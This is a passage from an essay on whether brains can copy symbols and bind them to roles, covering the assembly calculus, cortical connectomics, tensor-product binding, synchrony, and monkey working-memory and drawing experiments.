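With the fly's numbers, two odours that share half of their input would share about 37% of their Kenyon cells, compared with 5% for unrelated odours. In the example with 10,000 targets, the formula gives about 22%. Counting directly gives between 16% and 21%, depending on how ties among the neurons with four inputs are broken. The formula leaves out a factor that changes slowly with n and k. The overlap is useful to a fly, which should probably respond to similar odours in similar ways.

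It is less useful for symbols, because the same process magnifies errors. Suppose that 10 of the 100 neurons in the "dog" pattern are silent and 10 others fire instead. Only about 50 to 70 of the 100 winners will then be the right ones. If the winners pass their pattern on to a third area in the same way, the errors will grow again, whereas logic gates remove them at every step. Random projection can produce distinct copies, but a brain that used it to copy a symbol many times in a row would need some way to correct the errors.

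### The assembly calculus

Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues (2020), in *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*, propose a way to copy symbols through irregular wiring. Their model, the assembly calculus, treats assemblies of neurons roughly as a programming language treats data, with a set of operations that each reduce to the behaviour of simple model neurons.

The model divides the brain into areas, each with n excitatory neurons. Each neuron connects to any other neuron in its area with the same small probability p, and some areas also send random connections to others. Time advances in steps, and at each step only the k neurons in an area with the strongest input fire. If one neuron fires and a neuron it connects to fires at the next step, the synapse between them strengthens by a factor of 1 + β. This is a simple version of Hebbian learning. In typical simulations, an area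 had 10 million neurons, of which 10,000 could fire at once, with p = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

The model makes copies with an operation called projection. Suppose an assembly x in area A stands for "dog", and the model must copy it to area B.

1. Assembly x fires. The 10,000 neurons in B that happen to receive the most input from it fire in response.
2. Assembly x fires again. Neurons in B now receive input both from x and from the neurons in B that have just fired, and the synapses that took part in the first step are 10% stronger. A new set of 10,000 neurons wins, about half of them the same as before.
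3. This continues, with fewer newcomers each time, until no neuron wins that hasn't won before. In simulations this took about ten steps.

The neurons that remain are an assembly y, which will fire whenever x does. Because the process favours neurons that excite one another, y has unusually dense and strong internal connections. These connections provide the cleanup that random projection lacks. In one simulation, the team made a random 40% of an assembly's neurons fire, and nearly all the rest fired too if the assembly had formed thoroughly enough.

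The other operations build on projection.

| Operation | What it does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Creates a copy in another area that fires whenever the original does | Proofs and simulations |
| Reciprocal project | Creates a copy that can also make the original fire | Proofs and simulations |
| Associate | Makes two assemblies in one area share more neurons | Proofs and simulations |
| Pattern completion | Lets part of an assembly activate the rest | Simulations |
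| Merge | Creates an assembly with strong connections to and from two others | Proofs and simulations |
| Read, fire, inhibit, disinhibit | Detect which assembly has fired, make one fire, and switch areas off and on | Assumed |

The operations provably work "with high probability", which means they would fail only for a few unlucky arrangements of random connections. Early proofs required large synaptic changes at each step, but Papadimitriou and Vempala showed that projection also works with small ones. Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) used more realistic spiking neurons in *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*. They found that Hebbian learning could attach assemblies that encode structure to assemblies that encode content, which is one way to bind a word to a role.

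Papadimitriou and colleagues also proved that the complete system can carry out any computation that fits in a limited memory. The size of this memory is on the order of n/k bits under favourable assumptions (about 1,000 with the figures above) and √(n/k) bits under much weaker ones (about 30). They estimate that the system could in principle run any parallel computation of a few hundred steps with a few hundred registers. That is tiny for a computer but would be plenty for rewriting a sentence.

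### Are projections really copies?

A projected assembly contains different neurons from the original, so it is only a copy if something treats the two alike. Reciprocal projection, in which the new assembly can also make the original fire, is one way to arrange this. Suppose a store of words contains one assembly for "dog", and the areas for subjects and objects each hold a reciprocal projection of it. The two projections are tokens of one type because both can reactivate the same original, and a reader can use that reactivation to identify the word.

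A computer's wires copy any pattern immediately, whereas the assembly calculus has to build each copy by strengthening synapses. If each of the rewriting machine's 15 boxes were a brain area that had to be able to hold any of the 1,100 words, the brain would have to build 16,500 projections. Harpaz was therefore wrong that learning can't help, but right that copying takes much more work with irregular wiring.

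The copies also have to form quickly. Papadimitriou and Vempala suggest treating a step as about 20 milliseconds, so ten steps would take a fifth of a second, just fast enough for speech at about four syllables a second. The synapses have to strengthen within that time, and a synapse that takes part in all ten steps would become about 2.6 times as strong. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that few other models assume such rapid changes. If synapses in the cortex change more slowly, the brain could still use copies it had built earlier, but it couldn't make new ones in the middle of a sentence.

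Learning can also make symbols overlap. In an experiment with epilepsy patients, a neuron that responded to a familiar place began to respond to a familiar person after the patient saw a picture of the person there. The assembly calculus explains this as association. When the originals of two assemblies fire together, some neurons of each join the other, until the two share perhaps 8% to 10% of their neurons. That overlap shouldn't make the brain confuse the two, but symbols in a computer don't change at all when they are used together.

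Piccinini objects more broadly that the assembly calculus is among the models that are based more on engineering, behaviour or mathematics than on evidence about brains. He thinks using assemblies as digits would still require the precise timing and control that he finds no sign of in the nervous system. He adds that digital computation needs precise connections, while brains have a "small-world" organisation, a mixture of order and randomness in which neurons form clusters but a short path links any two neurons.

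I think the part about precise connections is mistaken, at least for copying. Projection works through purely random connections, and Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that the kind of clustering found in real cortex would make assemblies more stable. The part about timing and control is much stronger. The model's neurons all fire in step, which Papadimitriou and Vempala call an unrealistic assumption. The model also needs outside control to select which areas to switch on, which assembly should fire and when to stop. Papadimitriou and colleagues admit that these control operations lack the biological support the other operations have, and that they were added to make the system programmable.

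In the paper's example, the program produces "The boy kicks the ball" by first finding the assemblies for the verb, the subject and the object. It then projects them to three separate areas and merges the verb with the object, then the result with the subject. The paper describes the projecting and merging in detail but assumes, without explaining how, that the brain can search tens of thousands of word assemblies and pick the right three.

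Some evidence suggests that random wiring can at least support a sequence of states. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* models a randomly connected network that moved from one persistent pattern of activity to another as inputs arrived. The pattern it ended in depended on the whole series of inputs, which makes the network a finite state machine. Such a machine could keep track of a fixed routine, but it has no expandable memory, so it can't, for example, recognise palindromes of arbitrary length.

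### How specific cortical connections are

The assembly calculus is built on Harpaz's premise but exaggerates it, since real connections aren't completely random. Neuroscientists can now check how far from random they are. In 1979, Francis Crick gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of the impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in the MICrONS project, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut that part of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used software to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

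Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether neurons connect selectively. Neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, so even an axon that connected at random to the neurons it touched would tend to link similar neurons. Ding's team therefore compared the neurons that an axon connected to with others whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the same axon but received no synapse from it. The analysis covered 148 sending neurons, whose axons people had checked by hand, and 4,811 receiving neurons.

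Even after this correction, neurons that responded similarly to videos were more likely to connect. This held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Once an axon and a dendrite had met, a synapse was more likely if the two neurons responded to similar features. Responding to the same part of the visual field affected where axons went, but generally didn't make a synapse more likely where they met a dendrite.

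This rule doesn't explain why neurons that received input from the same cell resembled one another more than they would if each had been chosen only for its resemblance to that cell. Bae and colleagues also report that inhibitory neurons connect selectively to particular types of cell.

So which individual neurons connect depends partly on how similarly they respond, but the wiring is far less precise than a computer's. An axon in the primary visual cortex formed only about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres that it ran alongside other neurons' dendrites, and similarity of response only changed the probability of a connection. Among pairs that did connect, the correlation between similarity and synapse size was only 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. These figures may somewhat understate the effect of similarity, because the reconstruction missed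 some connections and the team would have counted those pairs as unconnected.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used different measures of similarity and found the same preference in 706 connected pairs. Its data came from the same mouse, however, so the result isn't independent confirmation. The visual cortex may also be a poor guide to areas that handle words, and mice may not have comparable areas.

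Experience seems to shape these connections, which may be the most important thing about them for symbols. Ding's team trained an artificial network to classify images, starting without any preference for connecting similar units. It developed a preference about as strong as the mouse's, and removing the connections between similar units damaged its performance more than removing the same number of others. The mouse results also fit Hebbian learning, although a wiring diagram from a single moment can't show how the connections arose. If learning does shape them, copying doesn't require precise wiring at birth. The biologist Gerald Edelman stressed that no two brains have the same wiring, but this doesn't prevent copying either, because each brain's readers only need to work with that brain's wiring.

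### How a reader could learn which patterns are copies

Smell is a real example of a brain treating two patterns as the same thing. Each half of the olfactory cortex receives signals directly from the nostril on its own side and indirectly, through the other half of the brain, from the opposite nostril. The connections to the cortex follow no spatial map that could align the two sets of signals. Yet *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that individual neurons in mice respond similarly to an odour whichever nostril it enters. A decoder trained to identify odours from one nostril worked very well on the other. The responses still differed enough to show which nostril the odour had entered, much as the two tokens of "dog" have the same meaning but sit in different boxes.

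According to that study's calculations, purely random connections could not produce such a good match, but Hebbian learning could. An odour normally enters both nostrils at once, so a cortical neuron that fires for banana on the left will usually be firing when the banana signal arrives from the right. The synapses that carry that signal grow stronger, and eventually either signal is enough to make the neuron fire. If this is correct, the brain learns to treat two irregular patterns alike using only a simple rule for changing synapses. That would partly answer Robinson, because the rule doesn't manipulate symbols and so starts no regress.

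But orderly wiring could explain some or all of the match. *Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception* describes a pathway that links matching spots in the left and right olfactory bulbs. An odour on one side could therefore activate matching spots in both bulbs, and each half of the cortex would receive the signal from the bulb on its own side. In that case, the brain would be copying the odour through something like a computer's matched wires before the signals reached the irregular connections.

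Learning from coincidence is also much easier for odours than it would be for words. The two nostrils nearly always smell the same thing, so a neuron can treat signals that arrive together as equivalent. In "dog bites man", the patterns for "dog" and "man" are also active at about the same time, and a reader that treated them as equivalent could not tell the two words apart. The brain would therefore need a mechanism that lets the reader learn only while a copy and its own original are active. The assembly calculus does this by switching areas on and off at the right moments, but this is the part of the model with the least biological support.

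Researchers who use the model have often avoided this problem by supplying the symbols themselves. According to *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026), which applies the assembly calculus to speech sounds, an earlier program for analysing sentences used predefined word assemblies. *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) notes that the original calculus had no command for learning, and shows that assemblies can learn to sort inputs into categories if the categories are different enough. Such learning could enable a reader to recognise "dog" in one area, but it doesn't explain how the reader would recognise the word in another area, where the pattern is different, without learning it again.

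The problem is clearest with new words. Someone who hears the name "Ibbonif" for the first time can immediately understand it as the subject or object of a sentence, before any neuron could have learned which pattern represents it in each brain area. A computer does this easily because its registers are all wired and read in the same way. A brain that copies symbols through irregular connections could do it if each copy were linked back to a single original, but it would have to build those links within a second or so of hearing the name, which nobody has yet observed neurons doing.

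## Binding symbols to roles

A brain that could copy "dog" and "man" into any area would still need a way to record who bites whom. This is one form of the binding problem, which also includes matching a colour to the right shape. The simplest way for neurons to hold two patterns at once is to add them together, but the sum doesn't record which pattern has which role.

Suppose two neurons represent "dog" as (1, 1) and "man" as (1, −1), where a negative number means firing below the resting rate. When both words are active, the neurons' activity adds up to (2, 0). The sum is the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog, so no neuron that receives only this sum could respond differently to the two events.

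A brain with unrelated neurons for the biting dog and the bitten dog could tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but its thoughts needn't be systematic, so it might be able to think one and not the other. A better solution would use the same representation of "dog" in both sentences and mark its role separately.

### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky (1990) worked out such a solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It multiplies word vectors by role vectors, and the result is called a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues later fitted this scheme to a language model.

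Let the agent (the one who bites) be (1, 0) and the patient (the one who gets bitten) be (0, 1). Multiplying each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector gives a grid, with a row for each number in the word and a column for each number in the role.

| Structure | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as agent | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Man as patient | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| "Dog bites man" (the sum of the two) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
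| "Man bites dog" | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The two sentences now differ. (The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role.) Multiplying each row by the agent's vector, entry by entry, and adding the products recovers the agent. For "dog bites man", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1. The result is (1, 1), which is "dog". The same calculation with the patient's vector gives (1, −1), which is "man".

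With these roles, the first column holds only the agent and the second only the patient, so the grid is little more than a pair of labelled boxes. But Smolensky's scheme also allows roles that overlap. Suppose the patient's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "Dog bites man" becomes 1.6, 0.8 in the top row and 0.4, −0.8 in the bottom row. Reading out the agent as before gives

(1.6, 0.4) = (1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −1)

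which is "dog" plus 0.6 of "man". Smolensky showed that for role vectors of equal length, the size of this intrusion is the cosine of the angle between them. Roles at right angles don't interfere at all, and similar roles interfere a great deal.

The reader can also recover the symbol exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Instead of the agent's own vector, it uses one that gives 1 for the agent and 0 for the patient. In this example, that vector is (1, −0.75), and it returns (1, 1), exactly the vector for "dog". But neurons are noisy, and this method magnifies noise when role vectors are similar. If the patient's vector were (0.99, 0.14), the reader would need roughly (1, −7), which would multiply any random fluctuation in the second column by about seven. A brain that used tensor products would therefore benefit from keeping its role vectors nearly at right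 angles to each other.

Holding two sentences at once causes a different problem. The sum of "dog bites man" and "cat bites mouse" is identical to the sum of "dog bites mouse" and "cat bites man", because both contain the same two agents and the same two patients. Smolensky pointed out this ambiguity for pairs of letters. One remedy is to use more specific roles, such as "the one who bites the man", but the number of roles then grows with the number of things one can think about.

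### Nested thoughts and circular convolution

In "Mary knows that dog bites man", what Mary knows is itself a bound structure. Tensor products handle this by multiplying again, so "man" is multiplied by the patient role and then by a role for the thing known. If each word takes 100 numbers and each role takes 10, a simple sentence needs a grid of 1,000 numbers. A sentence inside another needs 10,000, and one more level of nesting needs 100,000.

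Tony Plate proposed a way to avoid this growth in the 1990s, using an operation called circular convolution. It compresses the grid by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. For a word x and a role y with n numbers each, entry k of the result is

zₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎

where the subscripts run from 0 to n − 1 and start again at 0 when they pass the end. The result has n numbers, just like the word, so it can serve as a part of a larger structure without taking up more room.

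Shrinking the grid makes the readout noisy. With the original roles, the grid for "dog bites man" shrinks to (0, 2) and the one for "man bites dog" shrinks to (2, 0), so the sentences remain distinct. But reading out the patient of "dog bites man" gives (2, 0), which is "dog" plus "man" and equally similar to both, because two numbers are too few to recover the patient.

Longer vectors with random entries work much better, because the unwanted part then resembles no particular word. Its accidental similarity to any given word falls roughly with the square root of the length, so it is about a tenth as large for vectors of 10,000 numbers as for vectors of 100. The reader still has to clean up the answer by comparing it with every known word and taking the closest. This restores some of the discreteness that graded activity lacks, but the brain then needs a store of clean words and a way to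 search it.

### Binding by timing

Neurons could also mark a binding by firing at the same time. To represent that a lion is larger than a monkey, the neurons for "lion" would fire together with those for "larger", and a moment later the neurons for "monkey" would fire together with those for "smaller". To represent the reverse, the "monkey" neurons would fire with the "larger" neurons, and the "lion" neurons with the "smaller" neurons. This could also represent "dog bites dog", because the same "dog" neurons could fire once with the neurons for each role.

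John Hummel and Keith Holyoak used this method in models of analogy published in 1997 and 2003. When the units for a pair such as "lion" and "larger" fire together, they activate units with similar meanings in a second situation stored in memory. The model strengthens the links between units that are active together, and these links gradually come to represent which thing in one situation corresponds to which thing in the other. The model can then copy a fact from one situation to the other, replacing each part with its counterpart.

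Timing limits how much a brain could hold at once. If each pair needed 25 milliseconds to itself and every pair had to fire again within 150 milliseconds, a brain could hold six pairs, or three relations like "larger than". That is close to what people can keep in mind. Timing also can't store anything for long, so Hummel and Holyoak's models use separate units for particular combinations in long-term memory.

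*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (Hummel and Heaton, 2025) argues that this kind of temporary binding is necessary for symbolic thought but not sufficient. Researchers have recorded synchronous firing of the relevant kind in monkeys, cats and insects, none of which seem capable of fully symbolic thought. A house cat in a strange room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on. To do this, it only needs to bind "can walk on" to whatever surface it sees.

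Hummel and Heaton think two further abilities are missing. The first is combining several bindings into a relation whose terms can all vary, such as "fits inside", where either term could be anything. Reaching for a glass doesn't require this ability because one term is always the hand, so the brain can represent "distance from hand" as a simple property of the glass. The second is matching whole structures to each other, as a student does when working out which quantities in a physics problem correspond to the letters in *f* = *ma*.

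The first ability would also resolve the ambiguity about two sentences, since it groups "dog" as agent with "man" as patient. It allows nesting too, because a complete relation can then fill a role in another relation. In 17 simulations, Hummel and Heaton compared systems with and without these abilities on tasks that could not be solved by detecting a telltale feature of the objects, and the results fitted their hypothesis.

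The simulations are better evidence about what such tasks require than about why animals such as cats don't do algebra. Neurons that share an input often fire together, so synchronous firing in an insect doesn't show that the insect uses synchrony to bind anything. But the logical point holds whatever the mechanism of binding is, so a scan or recording that shows items bound to roles may show an ability that bees also have.

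### Agents and patients in human brains

The best-known evidence from people comes from Frankland and Greene's *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex* (2015). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, while people read simple sentences. In the first of two experiments, activity in a region on the left side of the brain differed between sentences that used the same words in opposite roles. A classifier using this activity distinguished the sentences about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity patterns also predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences whose emotional effect depended on who kicked whom.

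In the second experiment, a classifier could identify the agent from activity in one part of this region and the patient from activity in a neighbouring part. Frankland and Greene compared the two parts to a computer's data registers. Such registers would be the simplest form of Smolensky's scheme, the pair of labelled boxes.

The low accuracy isn't a serious problem, since each point in an fMRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. But this averaging could also hide information about the patient in the agent's area, so it is risky to conclude that there is none. The scanner is also too slow to detect binding by the timing of neural firing.

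Similar results appear when people watch films instead of reading sentences. *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations* describes classifiers that used brain activity to identify whether, for example, a rabbit was punching a monkey or being punched by it. It also reports that classifiers trained on some people identified the roles from another person's brain activity with a mean accuracy of 66%, so different brains seem to represent these roles in similar ways.

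In a later study, *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, Frankland and Greene (2020) examined how general the roles are. They distinguished broad roles, such as "agent", from narrow ones, such as "chaser". They combined six nouns and eight verbs into 240 unusual sentences, like "the cow approached the crow", and analysed brain scans of 48 people who read each sentence once. They fitted a model to 200 of the sentences and used it to predict brain activity for the other 40, then repeated this with a different 40 left out.

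The temporal region from the earlier study reused broad roles, so it represented the moose as an agent in much the same way whatever the moose did. A region at the front of the brain reused narrow roles, such as the moose being the one who surprises. Part of the hippocampus responded with dissimilar patterns to sentences that had the same noun in the same narrow role, which might help keep memories of similar events apart.

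Broad roles are much closer than narrow ones to what a symbolic theory requires. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are 2,000 noun-role pairings for the two broad roles but 200,000 for the narrow ones. The experiment also tested narrow roles less severely. Each combination, such as the moose surprising something, occurred in five of the sentences, so it was usually in the model's training data. The frontal region might therefore contain a separate code for each combination, and the result wouldn't show that the region could form a code for a new combination from its parts.

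In two further fMRI studies, Frankland and Greene found that a region of the left middle temporal gyrus binds the verb to the patient but not to the agent. Linguists likewise treat "bites man" as a unit, but not "dog bites." If the finding is right, this region builds sentences in layers rather than just filling equivalent slots.

### Positions in a monkey's memory

Recordings of individual neurons in monkeys give a much clearer picture of how a brain can bind an item to a role. *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes two monkeys that had learned to remember short sequences of locations. Two or three dots appeared one after another, each at one of six places around a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkey had to look at the same places in the same order. The roles are "first", "second" and "third", and the locations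 fill them.

The team used a fluorescent protein that makes active neurons glow to record 3,609 neurons in one monkey and 1,716 in the other. During the delay, the activity separated into three planes in the population space, one for each position in the sequence and nearly at right angles to one another. Within each plane, the six locations formed a ring like the one on the screen, with smaller rings for later positions. Activity for a whole sequence was close to the sum of one point from each plane.

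Tensor products predict this when the roles are nearly at right angles. A model that used the same ring three times, scaled differently for each position, matched the data with scores between 0.95 and 0.99 (where 1 would be perfect). Between 32% and 38% of the neurons contributed to each plane, and many contributed to more than one, so the planes weren't separate groups of cells. Some neurons preferred different locations at different positions, so recording only one of these neurons would not have revealed a stable meaning.

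Several tests checked whether the planes were reusable. A decoder trained on some sequences worked on others, and one trained on sequences of two locations worked on sequences of three. The decoder for the second position still worked when a monkey got only the second location right. The decoders would not have worked this way if the memory had a separate code for every sequence.

But the first location could be decoded in 30 of the 33 patches of cortex, and later ones in only 21. The pattern for three-item sequences was also less clear in the second monkey. A decoder for the first position was nearly useless for the second, so any neurons that treat "top left" as the same place in both positions must translate between the planes. The code also changed as the monkeys went from seeing the dots to remembering them to looking back at them.

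Monkeys can also move items from one role to another. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues trained monkeys to remember a sequence and then keep or reverse its order, depending on a cue. When a monkey reversed the order, the items moved between the planes in two steps that used two temporary planes. A programmer swaps the contents of two registers in a similar way, by temporarily copying one into a third. This is probably the closest anyone has come to recording a brain rearranging a structure by rule, although the rule is simple and the monkeys had learned it through training.

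Location in the population space and timing may work together. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, recorded spikes and theta waves, a rhythm of a few cycles a second, in the same part of the brain. The timing of spikes relative to the rhythm was related to the planes for particular positions in the sequence, and this relation broke down when the monkeys made mistakes.

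These findings also have a less symbolic interpretation. The monkeys knew they would have to look at the dots in order, so the planes may represent steps in a plan of action rather than slots in a general-purpose list. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* treats them this way, and cites evidence that, unlike a computer's registers, the planes for different steps aren't independent. Connections between them seem to reflect the structure of the task, even while the animal rests.

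### When bindings go wrong

People sometimes remember the right features in the wrong combinations. Someone who saw a red square and a blue circle may report that the square was blue. Psychologists call this a swap error. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, estimated that swaps make up more than a third of responses when people try to remember eight items. When the question identifies an item by its location, people who make a swap most often report the item's nearest neighbour.

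Overlapping roles would produce this pattern. In the example with (0.6, 0.8), the answer to "who bit?" contains some "man", and a little noise might make "man" the stronger answer. The results from Xie's monkeys fit this too. The planes for neighbouring positions overlapped more than those for distant ones, and the overlap was greater later in the sequence. The monkeys also confused neighbouring positions more often than distant ones, and made more mistakes about order later in the sequence.

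People could make swaps because they mistake which item the question is about, rather than because they misremember which features belong together. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, found that people made more swaps when they remembered the feature identifying the item less precisely. If someone is unsure where the square was, they can easily recall the circle when asked about the square's location.

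Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, looked for the cause of swap errors in the brains of two monkeys. Each monkey saw two coloured squares, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which square mattered, and after another delay the monkey picked that square's colour on a colour wheel. One monkey swapped the colours on about 8% to 19% of trials and the other on 4% to 8%. Suppose the upper square was green and the lower one blue, and the monkey picked blue when the cue meant "upper". This error could have happened in at least three ways.

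| Fault | Activity before the cue | Activity after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong binding | Blue above, green below | Consistent with that mistaken memory |
| Misread cue | Correct | Cue means "lower", so blue is the target |
| Wrong selection | Correct | Cue means "upper", but blue is the target anyway |

Before the cue, there was no consistent sign that the monkeys remembered the colours in the wrong places, though one of them seems to have done so on some trials. After the cue, the activity on swap trials usually matched one of the mistaken patterns. One monkey mostly selected the wrong item, while the other sometimes did that and sometimes misread the cue. The monkeys mostly stored the bindings correctly but made errors in using them, so the control of memory looks like a weaker point than binding, at least for two well-separated items. Alleman and colleagues allow that items close together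 may also get confused in storage.

A recent study in people gives some support to binding by timing. Pagnotta, Santo-Angles and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 26 people as they remembered the locations of three coloured circles. During the delay, brain waves of 8 to 14 cycles a second kept a less consistent rhythm on swap trials, where people gave the location of the wrong circle, than on accurate ones. A model in which synchrony ties colours to locations had predicted this.

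Pagnotta and colleagues conclude that the unsteady rhythm is a hallmark of swaps, but their evidence is weak. When they compared swaps directly with other inaccurate trials, they found no significant difference, so an unsteady rhythm might go with poor memory in general. The sensors also couldn't show whether the neurons for a particular colour were in step with those for its location, which is what the theory is about.

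### Are the parts really there?

If a brain binds words to roles by multiplying them, it isn't obvious whether it has a language of thought or something that replaces one. On Fodor's view, the parts of a mental sentence must be physically present whenever the sentence is, and must help cause what happens next. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's vectors fail this test. Although one can calculate "dog" from the grid for "dog bites man", they argued, that doesn't make "dog" a part of the grid, and it can't cause anything if it isn't there.

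Smolensky accepts that processing needn't work on the parts. His aim in *Symbolic Functions From Neural Computation* is to compute symbolic functions "without computing over the symbols". For example, exchanging the two columns of the first grid above turns "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". This single operation works for any pair of words and never retrieves "dog" or "man". Smolensky proved that the basic operations of the programming language LISP, which take lists apart and put them together, also correspond to single operations on whole vectors.

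The same grid shows a weakness in Fodor and McLaughlin's test. When the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column is exactly (1, 1), so "dog" is physically there. When the patient's role changes to (0.6, 0.8), no column equals (1, 1), and "dog" no longer seems to be there. Yet Smolensky showed that if every unit adds up its weighted inputs, networks with the two kinds of code will behave identically, with a few qualifications. The physical presence of the parts then makes no difference to what such a network can do. It would be odd for a theory of thought to depend on it, especially one whose supporters usually treat the hardware as a separate matter.

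Real neurons have thresholds and don't simply add their inputs, so the equivalence no longer holds and the form of the code can matter. A neuron that receives signals from only part of a population may detect "dog" easily in one code and hardly at all in the other. This gives Fodor's side a better argument than the purely philosophical one.

Fodor and McLaughlin also required that a system's design guarantee systematic thought. A tensor-product network can be systematic, but someone could also wire one that isn't. Hadley, a computer scientist, observed that if this argument rules out Smolensky's network, it probably rules out every existing neural network. The problem may be the requirement rather than the networks, since a symbol system with a restrictive grammar would fail it too. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concedes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but maintains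 that their conclusion survives Smolensky's supposed counterexample.

The monkey recordings suggest a more practical test of whether the parts are real, which is whether one can change while the others stay the same, and whether behaviour changes accordingly. In Xie's planes, one location could be wrong while the others were right, and in Tian's experiment the locations moved from plane to plane when the monkey reversed the order. By that standard the locations are real parts, even though they share neurons. But the evidence is only correlational. A decisive experiment would shift the activity along the plane for the second position and check that the monkey changed only its second eye movement.

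Even then, the parts might not be symbols in the full sense. The remembered locations form a ring in which neighbours lie close together, and the monkeys tend to confuse neighbouring locations. The three positions in the sequence are distinct, but the locations that fill them vary by degrees, as in an analog code. This may not hold for words, because locations are naturally graded. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with items such as letters and numbers. If those items also occupied a separate plane for each position, but fell into sharply distinct clusters, the case for symbols would be much stronger.

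## Reusing learned units in new combinations

The locations that Xie's monkeys remembered differed by degree, so those recordings couldn't show whether a brain combines discrete units. Drawing is a better test, because people can handwrite thousands of words using a small set of practised strokes. In *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for such units, which they call action symbols, in two macaques that traced figures on a touchscreen. (Lucas Tian, who led the work, is not the Tian whose monkeys reversed remembered sequences.)

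### Three tests of a stroke

Each monkey first practised drawing simple shapes, such as circles and L-shapes, each in a single stroke. Nobody taught the monkeys where to start or which way to go, and the two settled on different strokes for the same shapes. This difference later let the team tell whether a monkey was reusing its own strokes or just following the lines on the screen.

On each trial, the monkey held a finger on a button while a figure appeared. It had to wait, usually for a second or two, before it could start drawing. This delay let the team record brain activity while the monkey was planning a stroke but not yet moving its hand. The monkey earned juice mainly for accuracy.

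Tian and colleagues reasoned that a symbol should have three properties, and they gave the monkeys a task for each.

| Property | Task | What a monkey with symbols would draw | What it might draw otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Familiar shapes in different places and sizes | The usual stroke, moved or resized | Nothing recognisable, if it had memorised each picture, or a stroke that began closer to its hand, if it was saving effort |
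| Categorical structure | Figures partway between two familiar shapes | One familiar stroke or the other | A stroke partway between them |
| Recombination | New figures made of several shapes | Its own familiar strokes in a new combination | Nothing recognisable, one continuous line, or several unfamiliar strokes |

To test invariance, the researchers moved the shapes by up to 9.6 centimetres and made the largest about twice the size of the smallest. Earlier studies had found that changes this large considerably alter arm muscle activity. The monkeys still drew each shape with its usual stroke.

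For the second test, the team made sets of figures that changed in equal steps from one familiar shape to another, such as from a U to a circle. They scored each drawing by its similarity to the two familiar strokes:

alignment = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the drawing's average distance from the monkey's usual drawings of the first shape, and d₂ is its average distance from those of the second. These distances compare the path of the finger and ignore size and location. If a drawing is 0.2 from the U drawings and 0.6 from the circle drawings, its score is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so it is much more like a U. A drawing equally far from both would score 0.5. (Even an ordinary U scores a little above 0, because a monkey never draws the same shape in exactly the same way twice.)

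In all 20 sets, the scores stayed low, jumped, and then stayed high. If the monkeys had simply traced the figures, the scores would have risen steadily across each set. Near the jump, a monkey shown the same picture drew a U on some trials and a circle on others.

The third test included figures, called characters, that joined between two and six simple shapes. The first time the monkeys saw a character, more than 74% of their strokes closely matched one of their own practised strokes, while fewer than 21% matched one of the other monkey's. The team also made artificial strokes by joining the first half of one practised stroke to the second half of another, and fewer than 43% of the monkeys' strokes matched any of these. The monkeys therefore seem to have reused whole strokes, not just smaller pieces of movement.

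The standard for a match was loose enough that about 97.5% of a monkey's drawings of single shapes would have passed. So up to a quarter of the strokes in new characters may not have been familiar units.

Training also encouraged the monkeys to break figures up in this way. Rockefeller University's press release *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time* emphasises that the monkeys could have traced the edges of the new figures but chose to recombine symbols. On practice characters, however, part of the reward depended on whether the number and placement of the strokes matched the shapes in the figure. That part didn't apply to new characters, but the habit could easily have carried over. The reward doesn't explain why each monkey used its own version of each stroke, since it didn't depend on the direction of drawing.

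### One area out of eight

The team placed two electrode arrays in each of eight areas of the frontal cortex and recorded an average of about 48 units per area. All three properties were strongest in the ventral premotor cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe. This area connects to the prefrontal cortex and to the motor cortex, which controls movement.

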